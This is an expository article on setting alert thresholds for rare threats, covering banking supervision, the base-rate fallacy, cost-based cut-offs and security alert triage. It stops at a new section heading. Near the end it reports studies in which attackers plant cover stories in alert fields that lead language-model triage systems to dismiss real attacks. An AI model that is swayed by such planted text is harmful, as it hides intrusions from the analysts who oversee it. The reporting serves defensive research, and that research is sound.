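# Monitoring large systems for rare threats: false alarms, missed threats and alert thresholds

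## Why most alarms about rare events are false, and when that is acceptable

Monitoring for rare threats means watching a large number of people, institutions or events, nearly all of them harmless, for the few that could do serious damage. Bank regulators, hospital nurses, airport baggage screeners and network security staff all do this work. They cannot examine everything closely, so they rely on signals (a ratio in a bank's accounts, a patient's heart rate, a shape on an X-ray image) and choose a level above which a signal deserves someone's attention. If they set that level low, most warnings are false, but setting it high lets some real threats pass without a warning. The choice is hardest where threats are rarest, because even an accurate signal can then produce many more false warnings than true ones.

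In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023, June 2024 version) argue that this difficulty limits financial supervision. Suppose a supervisor, human or AI, could monitor every threat vector, meaning every particular way serious harm could arise in the system, and assign each a probability, which they consider impossible. They argue that the supervisor would still need almost infinite resources to choose a threshold for each threat vector and work out how often it would raise false alarms or miss real threats. Because the system is complex and measurements of it are noisy, "the number of notifications would be very large, with mostly false positives". Such intrusive monitoring might also reduce desirable risk-taking so sharply that society would not accept it.

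These three claims are independent. Whether anyone can set all the thresholds depends on the supervisor's knowledge and resources. Whether most alerts would be false can be settled by arithmetic. Whether monitoring would discourage useful risks depends on how bankers behave under scrutiny, which only evidence can settle. A critic could also accept that most alerts would be false but deny that this is a reason to stop monitoring.

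The argument concerns systemic crises, in which much of a country's financial system breaks down. For day-to-day supervision (fraud, consumer protection, routine risk management in banks), Danielsson and Uthemann think AI generally helps, because data are ample, the rules mostly stay the same and mistakes do little harm. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019) estimate that abuse of clients occurs daily, large losses at a bank about ten times a century, the failure of a large bank five times, a local systemic banking crisis two or three times, and a global one once or twice.

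### Two errors and one threshold

In this invented example, a regulator is responsible for 1,000 banks. Ten of them will fail within a year unless someone steps in, and the other 990 are sound. The regulator is the supervisor, meaning whoever watches a system on others' behalf and can warn or intervene. It computes a distress score for each bank from the bank's accounts. When a score crosses the threshold, an examiner receives an alert and investigates.

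A false alarm is an alert about a sound bank, and a miss is a failing bank that sets off no alert. The base rate is the share of all monitored banks that are failing, here 1%. The detection rate is the share of failing banks that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound banks that do. Precision is the share of alerts that are about failing banks.

Statisticians also call these mistakes type I and type II errors, but sources differ on which is which. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, follows the usual convention of calling a false alarm a type I error and a missed crisis a type II error. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, reverse the labels. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid this confusion.

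No score separates sound banks from failing ones perfectly. Suppose the scores of sound banks form a bell curve centred on 0, and those of failing banks form one centred on 2. Each curve has a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two-thirds of its scores lie within 1 of the centre. The curves overlap, so some sound banks score higher than some failing ones. If every bank that scores above a threshold triggers an alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound banks above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of failing banks below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the miss rate.

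The table shows the outcome for three thresholds when noisier measurements double the standard deviation of each curve but leave the centres at 0 and 2.

| Threshold | Failing banks caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Precision | Caught, noise doubled | False alarms, noise doubled | Precision, noise doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 157 | 5% | 6.9 | 305 | 2% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 23 | 18% | 5.0 | 157 | 3% |
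| 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 54% | 3.1 | 66 | 4% |

With the sharper score, most alerts can be correct if the regulator accepts missing more than eight in ten failures. With the noisier score, precision does not exceed 5% at any of the three thresholds. To catch 8.4 failing banks again, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 0 and flag 495 sound banks, half of all the sound ones. These results support the importance that Danielsson and Uthemann give to noise.

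Data on financial crises show the same trade-off. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood and colleagues (2022) tested warnings based on growth in business debt and share prices. When the cut-offs were loose enough to catch 80% of crises, about 21% of the warnings came before a crisis. When the cut-offs were so strict that they caught only 20% of crises, 80% of the warnings did. Whether most warnings are false therefore depends on the choice of threshold as much as on the financial system. A supervisor can set a threshold strict enough that most alerts about rare events are true, but will then get no warning before most of the events.

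### From the detection rate to the share of alerts that are true

Precision follows from the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, and take N cases. Of these, bN are threats, and bdN of the threats set off an alert. The remaining (1 − b)N cases are harmless, and (1 − b)fN of them set off an alert too. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts, N cancels:

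precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, applied to alerts.

The typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, spends one year in 43 in a systemic crisis, a figure Danielsson and Uthemann draw from a database kept by the economists Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia. Suppose a warning system detects 80% of crisis years and raises a false alarm in 5% of calm ones, which would be very good by the standard of the results above. In 4,300 country-years, it would catch 80 of the 100 crisis years and raise a false alarm in 210 of the 4,200 calm years. Of its 290 alerts, 80 would be true, or about 28%.

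Suppose a threat is present in one case out of 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. Among a million cases there are 100 threats, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases, so only about 1% of its alerts are true.

Many people expect the second answer to be 99%. They confuse how often a threat sets off the alarm with how often an alarm means a threat, and they ignore how rare the threat is. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. In experiments, people tend to disregard general frequencies once they have details of a particular case, even details of little relevance. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed this to judging by resemblance. People take the flagged case for a threat because it looks like one.

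Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio of true alerts to false ones equals b/(1 − b) multiplied by d/f. In the crisis example, that is 1/42 times 16. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 28% to 32%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% increases it to 43%. For rare threats, improving precision depends almost entirely on reducing false alarms, because there are so many harmless cases.

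By the same ratio, Danielsson and Uthemann are right that most alerts are false whenever the false-alarm rate f is larger than bd/(1 − b). For a country with one crisis year in 43 and a detection rate of 80%, that point is a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%. For the threat present in one case out of 10,000, it is about 0.01%. Few instruments of any kind have a false-alarm rate that low, and a supervisor who runs a separate detector for every threat vector gets the false alarms from all of them. The claim therefore holds for a system-wide search unless the thresholds are so high that the search finds very little.

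### When a mostly wrong alarm is worth having

A smoke detector that goes off fifty times for burnt toast and once for a fire has a precision of about 2%. Few people would throw it out, because losing the house is far worse than having to open a window.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm. Let M be the net cost of a miss: the harm that follows when nobody raises the alarm, less the harm and expense that would have followed if somebody had. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a threat at p. An alert is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. The alert is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, and solving for p gives the rule:

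alert when p > F / (F + M)

If a missed threat does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert is worth raising when the probability of a real threat is above 1/51, or about 2%. For cases right at that cut-off, the supervisor should accept 50 false alarms to catch one real threat.

The rule gives different results for the two worked examples. If M is 50 times F, the crisis warning system costs 210F in false alarms and saves 80 × 50F = 4,000F, so it is well worth having although 72% of its alerts are wrong. The detector for the threat in one case out of 10,000 costs 9,999F and saves 99 × 50F = 4,950F, so it does more harm than good despite its 99% detection rate. It would be worth using only if a miss cost more than about 101 times as much as a false alarm. Even a system with low precision is worth using if its precision is above the cut-off that the costs imply.

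The cut-off applies to the weakest alert, while precision is an average over all alerts. If the cut-off is 2%, a system with a precision of 28% may therefore raise too few alerts, because it may not flag cases with a probability of 5% or 10%.

For the regulator with 1,000 banks, and with M again at 50 times F, the rule gives a threshold score of about 1.34. At that threshold the regulator catches seven or eight of the ten failing banks and gets 89 false alarms, so roughly 92% of alerts are false even at the best setting. Counting each miss as 50F, the total loss is about 217F, compared with 500F for a regulator who never issues an alert. If the noise doubles, the best threshold rises to about 2.37, the regulator catches only four of the ten, and the total loss is about 403F. The added noise removes two-thirds of the benefit of issuing alerts, and adjusting the threshold can't recover it.

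Doctors had this rule long before financial supervisors took an interest in it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived the probabilities of disease at which a physician should withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the treatment threshold when no further test is available as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting M for B and F for H gives F/(F + M).

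One lesson for other supervisors comes from the middle option in the medical version, the test. An alert can lead to a check before any drastic action. If it triggers only a telephone call or a closer look at the accounts, F is small and a very low cut-off makes sense. Greenwood and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for crises: a policymaker could take mild precautions on a loose criterion and reserve strong ones for a strict criterion. When a supervisor complains that most alerts are false, the problem may be how the organisation responds to them.

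Data alone cannot determine the cut-off. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment, such as bleeding caused by a blood thinner, against the harm of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the cut-off, so two patients with identical test results can make opposite choices without either being wrong. The cut-off also depends on how well the treatment works, and one that prevents half as much of the disease's harm needs twice the probability of disease to justify it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not used the threshold model widely, because its cut-offs looked implausibly far from those doctors use.

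Sarlin and von Schweinitz applied the idea to warnings of financial crises. The usual practice had been to estimate the probability of a crisis from past data, then choose the threshold that performed best on the same data. They found that thresholds chosen this way change whenever new data arrive, so a warning can appear or vanish even though the economy's vulnerability has not changed. They propose fixing the threshold beforehand, based only on the policymaker's preferences. For example, a policymaker who signals at any probability above 20% accepts up to four false alarms for each crisis caught. They re-estimated two published models, one of currency crises and one of systemic financial crises, and ran simulations. The fixed thresholds did as well as the fitted ones or better on data not used to fit the models. Because crises are rare and costly, they add, policymakers would usually choose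 a threshold below 50%.

This result weakens part of Danielsson and Uthemann's case. They assume that the supervisor has a probability for every threat vector, then treat setting the thresholds as a further impossible task. But given trustworthy probabilities, the thresholds are easy to set. Each follows from a ratio of costs, and threat vectors with the same ratio can share one. If the probabilities are right, they also give the expected number of errors. Adding up 1 − p over all the cases flagged gives the expected number of false alarms, and adding up p over the cases not flagged gives the expected number of misses. The hard part is getting trustworthy probabilities, which Danielsson and Uthemann assume for the sake of argument, and estimating the costs. Their claim about risk-taking amounts to saying that F is large, because a false alarm burdens the bank it concerns and also discourages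 others from lending and investing in ways that society wants.

### What defeats the rule when events are rare

The cost rule needs a probability, which for a rare event depends on a base rate that nobody knows well. The figure of one crisis year in 43 comes from one database. Greenwood and colleagues, using a different list of crises and set of countries, use a 4% chance that a crisis begins in any given year. For the same warning system, replacing 1/43 with 4% in the precision formula raises the share of alerts that are true from 28% to 40%.

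Part of the uncertainty is over what counts as a crisis. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2026) list 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. To count as a crisis, an episode must show significant distress in the banking system and normally also at least three of six kinds of large government intervention. They say the numerical limits in these criteria rest on judgment. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the central bank's emergency lending reached 4.5% of the liabilities of the country's banking system, below the 5% limit. Partly for that reason, the episode is not on the list, and a system that had warned about Switzerland in 2022 would be recorded as having raised a false alarm.

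Later editions of the list also add past episodes. The 2026 edition adds 13 episodes to the previous (2020) edition, and eight of them began between 2014 and 2016, including those in Ghana, Angola and Kazakhstan. Anyone who scored a warning system against the older list would have counted the lack of an alarm in those countries as correct.

Past frequencies also describe the places where supervisors were already looking. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that crises emerge where supervisors are not monitoring, because after each crisis the authorities guard against a repeat of it. Deliberate attackers make this worse, since they need to find only one weakness while defenders must watch the entire system. The 2023 paper cites Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.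 A bank that knows which score triggers an alert has a reason to arrange its accounts to score just below it, which shifts the failing banks' bell curve to the left. The detection rate measured last year is then too high for this year. Monitoring known weaknesses is still useful, because they stay closed only while someone watches them. But supervisors should not infer from a low base rate for familiar threats that threats overall are rare.

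Estimates of what a crisis costs also differ, by enough to move the cut-off a long way. Greenwood and colleagues put the loss at about 150% of a year's GDP, following a review by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets standards for banks. The review averaged studies that allow for a permanent fall in output and got 145%. Laeven and Valencia count only the first four years and find a median loss of about 32% of GDP in high-income countries. They caution that other shocks at the time of a crisis cause some of that loss.

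Suppose that early action averts a tenth of the loss and that acting on a false alarm costs 0.3% of GDP (both figures are invented). With the larger estimate, M is 15% of GDP and the cut-off is about 2%. With the smaller, M is 3.2% of GDP and the cut-off is nearly 9%. A country with an estimated 5% chance of a crisis would therefore get a warning only under the larger estimate. Nobody has real figures to replace the invented ones. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous estimates of how much of a crisis early action prevents, or of how much output it sacrifices when no crisis was coming.

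F, the harm done by a false alarm, may vary with conditions. Danielsson notes in his slides that lower thresholds for action can synchronise early exits. If many institutions sell at once in response to the same faint signal, they can cause the trouble they feared. A false alarm might therefore do considerably more harm in a nervous market than on a calm day, when it wastes an afternoon's work.

A supervisor can measure a warning system's false-alarm rate fairly soon because harmless cases are plentiful. A typical OECD country has 42 calm years for every crisis year. The miss rate takes longer to measure because crises are rare. Suppose a system has faced ten crises and caught them all. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of that record is (1 − m)^10, which falls to 5% when m is about 26%. So at 95% confidence, a perfect score on ten crises is compatible with any miss rate up to about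 26%. A system that misses one crisis in four would still catch all ten about one time in 18.

The 26% depends on the convention of using a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side of a higher miss rate. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, a help page for statistical software, explains that the usual two-sided method leaves only 2.5% on that side, so an interval labeled 95% really gives 97.5% confidence when the count is zero. By that method, the limit for ten crises is about 31%.

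For longer records there is a shortcut, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. After n operations without the complication, where n is above 30, the highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence is 3/n. By the same rule, a supervisor would need to see a warning system catch 60 crises in a row to conclude, at the same confidence, that it misses no more than 5% of them. In a country with one crisis every 43 years, that would take about 2,600 years.

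Pooling countries yields 164 crises in the database but fewer independent tests of a warning system, because the crises came in waves. Laeven and Valencia show waves in Latin America in the early 1980s, the former Soviet Union and then Asia in the 1990s, and much of the rich world in 2008. Twenty crises caused by the same shock in the same year are closer to one test than to twenty. The data also can't show whether an alert was false when a supervisor acted on it and no crisis followed, because the action may have prevented one.

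*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% limits adopted out of caution can backfire when someone uses them in later calculations or decisions. Suppose a supervisor has listed 1,000 threat vectors, none of which has caused a disaster in 50 years of records, and plans on the upper limit for each to be safe. The shortcut puts that limit at 3/50, or 6% a year. If the supervisor treats the limits as probabilities, the expected number of disasters is 60 a year, even though the records contain none. Every threat vector would also exceed a 2% cut-off, so the rule would call for a constant alert on all of them.

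The article recommends being candid instead of conservative. That means expressing everything already known about the risk as an explicit prior (a statement of how likely each possible value seemed before the data came in) and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision. Using a prior meant to express no prior knowledge doesn't remove the need to choose, because there are several such priors and they can give different results. For the warning system that caught ten crises out of ten, a prior that treats every miss rate as equally likely gives an expected miss rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 4.5%.

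## Computer intrusion alarms: thresholds for thousands of detectors at once

Researchers can test warning systems much faster on computer networks than on financial crises. Software that monitors a large network can score millions of events a day, and an analyst can often tell within minutes whether an alert was false. Researchers have worked on false alarms in this field for more than 25 years, and some have found ways to set thousands of thresholds at once.

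### How staff watch a network

Many organisations run or hire a security operations centre, a team of analysts who read alerts about the organisation's computers and decide which to investigate. The team is the supervisor here. Its software records logins, running programs and traffic between machines, and searches these records in two ways. Signature detection looks for patterns known from earlier attacks, so it misses new kinds of attack. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a machine or user and flags large departures from it. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it also flags harmless new behaviour, and a patient attacker can train it to accept hostile activity as normal.

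Each signature covers roughly one threat vector, so a large collection of them is a practical attempt at the system-wide search that Danielsson and Uthemann describe. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied a commercial centre with about 290,000 such rules. Over 390 days at two client organisations, the rules produced about 30 million alerts. The analysts reported 42 incidents, meaning cases where at least one step of an attack succeeded, or one incident for about every 700,000 alerts. Excluding rules that serve only as background information, just 791 fired, and about 80% of those raised less than one alert a day. A small number of rules caused most of the needless work. One of them flags every outgoing web request that carries the default label of the programming language Go, because some malware uses that label, but many harmless programs use it too.

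The centre sets its own thresholds by switching rules off, rewriting them to require more evidence or limiting how often they can fire. Discarding rules that look obsolete would be risky, because ten of the 42 incidents set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. Another four set off only rules less than about a week old. The centre believes, from its dealings with clients, that it missed no incidents, but clients would not complain about an intrusion they hadn't noticed.

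### Why false alarms set the limit

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published by the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson in 2000, describes a hypothetical installation with a few dozen workstations. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day, so even a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of only about 66%. If it catches 70% of them, precision is 58%. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion.

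Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits intrusion detection systems, and that it would have to be about 1 in 100,000. This figure assumes that a security officer stops taking alerts seriously once about half of them are false. Axelsson borrowed the assumption from studies of power stations and factories, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The rule from the previous section, which weighs the harm of missed intrusions against that of false alarms, would be more lenient. It would accept 100 false alarms for catching two intrusions if a missed intrusion does more than 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. Axelsson's limit can be much stricter because it depends on how many alerts staff can read and are willing to believe.

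When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, anomaly detectors raised false alarms far too often to meet it, while the best signature systems came close. Those results are old, but the problem has recurred. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, built a detector for attackers' misuse of programs that come with Windows. It averaged about 99% accuracy in tests, but on a live stream of commands it produced many more false alarms than Stamp had expected, because nearly all the commands were harmless.

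Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts would be needed to check the false alarms from a detector with a typical published error rate. The calculation uses a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would raise about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, each shift needs about 36,900 analysts, and four shifts need about 147,600.

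No centre has a staff like that, and none sees that many alerts. A single file transfer can take thousands of packets, so counting by packet can count one mistake thousands of times, and software can merge repeated alerts before anyone reads them. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one tool, and traffic has grown since 2011. It does show that a detector whose error rate looks tiny in a research paper can be useless in practice. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of alerts that are false and the share of attacks missed, so many published rates cannot be compared.

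### What a working centre records

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. For the last 20 months, the researchers could sort alerts by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of the alerts in those months, and failed attempts for at least 27%. At least 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched the activity it describes but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the centre had commissioned. The causes of the rest remain unknown.

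Analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, likewise attributed most false alarms to benign triggers. This qualifies Danielsson and Uthemann's explanation that noisy measurement makes most alerts false. In these cases the software measured the activity correctly but had no information showing that it was permitted, and a more precise sensor would not supply that information.

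The 0.01% consists of 1,114 alerts from three attacks. One attack produced 1,101 of them because the intruder used a captured database server to scan other machines and try to log in to them. Another, in which someone mined cryptocurrency from an internal account, set off one alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. Over the full four years, four of the 11 successful attacks set off no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from account owners or other sources. That is a miss rate of 36%, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 69%.

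An alert does little harm to the people who use the network if an analyst only reads it. Since 2020, though, the supercomputing centre has had a router that blocks some suspicious addresses automatically. It handled about 45% of alerts in the period that Yang and colleagues sorted by cause, and nearly four in ten of those were benign triggers. Commissioned tests account for many benign triggers, so the figure overstates the harm to researchers, but it shows that false alarms can burden the people being monitored once software acts on them. The centre also keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, which makes attacks harder to tell from ordinary use. A stricter perimeter would make monitoring easier but would hinder the work the centre exists to support.

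After automatic blocking, about 13,764 alerts a day remained. At Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, nine people reading alerts for eight hours straight would get through 864, or 6%. Alert loads vary across other organisations, partly because they count alerts at different stages of filtering. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. *SherAgent* (2026) reports hundreds of high-priority alerts a day even after filtering, each of which takes an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours.

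### A thousand tests at once

Suppose 1,000 detectors each look for a different threat once a minute, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%. When nothing is wrong, they produce about ten false alarms a minute, or 14,400 a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of a minute with no false alarms is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The strict remedy, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a round to 1%, each of 1,000 detectors may have a rate of only 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. This works whether or not the tests are independent, but it greatly increases the number of missed threats. With the bell curves from the example of the 1,000 banks, where harmless cases are centred on 0 and threats on 2, the correction raises the threshold from 2.33 to 4.26, and the detection rate falls from 37%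 to about 1%. Even with a much stronger signal, where threats are centred on 4, the rate falls from 95% to 40%. Each threat added to the list makes all the others harder to detect, and if the list grows to 100,000, the rate falls further, to 12%.

A less strict approach limits the share of alerts that are false. The usual procedure, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, ranks the results of a round from most to least suspicious and sets the threshold according to how many stand out. If the limit is 20% and 50 of the 1,000 detectors signal at the 1% level, about ten of those signals would be expected by chance, so all 50 alerts can go out. If only 12 signal, chance could account for nearly all of them, so the procedure requires stronger evidence. The approach helps most when one attack disturbs many things at once. It helps little when a threat affects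 only one detector, because that detector must pass a threshold of 0.2/1,000, which is the strict correction with 20% in place of 1%.

Attacks on networks often leave several weak signals, which software can add up before anyone sees an alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Signatures caught 73% of attacks with 4,640 false alarms a day, but almost none when limited to ten false alarms a day. Within that limit, 71% of attacks were caught by a system that combined signals about the same person or machine, gave more weight to rare signals and passed suspicion on to linked accounts and devices. When the network had ten times as many people and machines, the share of attacks caught by a similar system within the same limit fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to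 stand out against ten times as much harmless activity.

### Starting from what staff can read

Canale's limit of ten false alarms a day is an alert budget. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, showed how to derive thresholds from such a budget. In their method each detector keeps a statistical model of normal activity. For every new event it computes a p-value, the probability that the model gives to an event at least that unusual. This puts all detectors on one scale, whatever they measure. If the model is right, at most a fraction β of events will have a p-value of β or less. So if N scores arrive each minute and staff can read R alerts a minute, the threshold is

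β = R / N

and the expected number of alerts is at most βN, which equals R. All the detectors can share this β, and software can recalculate it every minute as traffic changes.

Bridges and colleagues tried this on five and a half hours of synthetic traffic. They gave each of 1,246 machines two detectors, one for the ports it used (numbered channels for different kinds of traffic) and one for the balance between data sent and received. The 2,492 detectors produced about 1.57 million scores, or 4,646 a minute. For a limit of one alert a minute, the threshold β came to about 0.0002. It produced 0.64 alerts a minute, and a version recalculated every minute produced 0.43. Two common p-value thresholds, 0.003 and 0.02, produced about 14 and 50 alerts a minute.

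A single division therefore set thresholds for nearly 2,500 detectors, which counts against Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that the number of threat vectors makes the task impossible. But their claim also covers error rates, and a budget determines only the number of alerts. In this test, the fixed threshold flagged 0.40% of the attack traffic and the recalculated one 0.21%. The attack was still noticed because it opened with a crude scan of the network that set off dozens of alerts at once. A quieter intruder might have set off none, and the formula would not have revealed the miss. The formula also doesn't show whether a centre's budget is large enough. A centre needs more analysts if alerts just below the threshold are still likely enough to be real to pass the cost rule.

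The guarantee also fails when the model of normal activity is wrong. Bridges and colleagues applied the method to real traffic from an office of about 50 researchers, using an existing detector that assumed readings followed a bell curve. A threshold that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60, because extreme readings were much more common than they would be under a bell curve. They treat such overruns as a sign that the model needs refitting. An attacker could also flood the network with traffic, which raises N and so lowers β. They suggest adding a separate detector for traffic volume. Even a sound budget holds only on average. When Canale fixed thresholds in advance to allow ten false alarms a day, the better systems averaged between 8.7 and 11.0, but each exceeded ten in two to four of seven simulated networks.

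Analysts can also work without a threshold by reading down a ranked list until their time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ranking on eight sets of alerts. Their score combined a rule's severity with the number, variety, rarity and irregularity of alerts on the same machine. It placed a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. This still leaves analysts a lot to read when true alerts are very rare, because on average 8% of the false alerts rank above a true one. At the supercomputing centre, that would be about 1,100 false alerts a day.

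### Two tests in a row

A second test, run only on the events that the first one flags, can raise precision. For example, if a million events include 100 attacks, and two independent tests each have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first test catches 90 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless events, so its precision is 0.9%. The second catches 81 of the 90 attacks and flags about 100 of the 9,999 harmless events. Precision rises to 45%, but the second test misses nine more attacks.

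The gain depends on the tests making different mistakes. Suppose the second test still wrongly flags 1% of harmless events overall, but 10% of those the first test wrongly flagged. Then 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is 7.5%. At 50%, about 5,000 remain and precision is 1.6%, hardly better than with one test. Benign triggers make such overlap likely. For example, a commissioned security test looks like an attack to every detector that sees only the traffic, and adding similar software won't show that someone authorised it. A second stage needs information that the first one lacked, such as a list of approved tests or a call to the machine's owner.

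Some second stages have worked very well where they were built. Roelofs (2024) reported one at a company with more than 50,000 employees that combined the alerts of many detectors and found all 592 attacks with two false alarms. Such results may not carry over to attacks unlike those in the evaluation.

### Language models that sort alerts

Since 2025 much of the research on second stages has used language models, which can read an alert, look up related records and decide whether an analyst should see it. High accuracy in small tests can still mean many false alarms when real attacks are rare. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96 of 100 alerts correctly. Half of the alerts were real attacks, and all four mistakes were false alarms among the 50 harmless ones, a rate of 8%. If one alert in 10,000 were real, as at the supercomputing centre, the same error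 rates would produce about 800 false alarms for each true one. GPT-5 made no false alarms on 30 harmless alerts, but with so small a sample its true false-alarm rate could be up to nearly 10%. It also missed one of the five attacks.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and made the model search for its own evidence. The paper tested five common ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When a search returned nothing, the model tended to conclude that nothing was wrong. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132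 correct ones to wrong.

The methods also tended to miss the same attacks. All five missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas if their errors had been independent, all five would have missed about nine at most. Pooling the methods would still have helped, because at least one of them caught each of the other 199 alerts, but it would have helped less than their separate miss rates suggest.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several copies of the model. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This arrangement missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Their figures imply that about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts reached analysts, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. At that rate, the supercomputing centre's 13,764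 daily alerts would shrink to about 160, which nine people could read, although only about one in a hundred would point to a real attack. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher at a real centre, because many of the harmless alerts in the test were as routine as a successful email login.

Newer models gave a less favourable result in Canale's simulated network. Gemini 4 and a smaller Gemini model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three. But Gemini 4 also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had caught, and the smaller model did so for 17, so those attacks did not appear in the analysts' queue. Attackers could make this worse by writing cover stories into fields they control, such as a note that engineers had authorised a tool for an urgent repair. With up to eight attempts per attack, such stories got the smaller model to dismiss 56% of the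 attacks it had not already dismissed. With up to four attempts, they got Gemini 4 to dismiss 17% of the attacks it had not already dismissed.

Training can set a threshold without anyone choosing it. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for dismissing a false alarm and 0 for passing it on. For a real attack, the reward was −1 for dismissing it and 0.5 for passing it on. Dismissing an alert therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%, which makes a miss only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. After training, the model wrongly dismissed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36% before. Canale suggests that the reward caused this but could not confirm it, and making the penalty for dismissing an attack five times as large gave mixed results.

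Limiting which alerts the model could dismiss worked better. In Canale's recommended system, a fixed rule sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model may dismiss others only when its stated confidence is high. In three simulated networks, the earlier stages caught 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, though it dismissed four attacks in three further networks. The earlier stages were a larger weakness than the model. The system caught 88% of attacks of the types for which Canale had tuned the detection rules, but only 17% of other attacks.

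## Credit booms as a warning of banking crises

Unlike a network analyst, a central bank that warns of a banking crisis may wait years to learn whether the alert was false. It also has few past crises to learn from, since its own country has one only about every 20 to 25 years. Economists therefore pool data from many countries and watch a few slow-moving indicators instead of thousands of fast ones. The indicator with the best record is a long rise in private debt relative to the size of the economy. International banking standards have linked a capital requirement to it since 2010, making it a rare example of a crisis alert with a published threshold and an agreed response.

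### Scoring alerts that come years early

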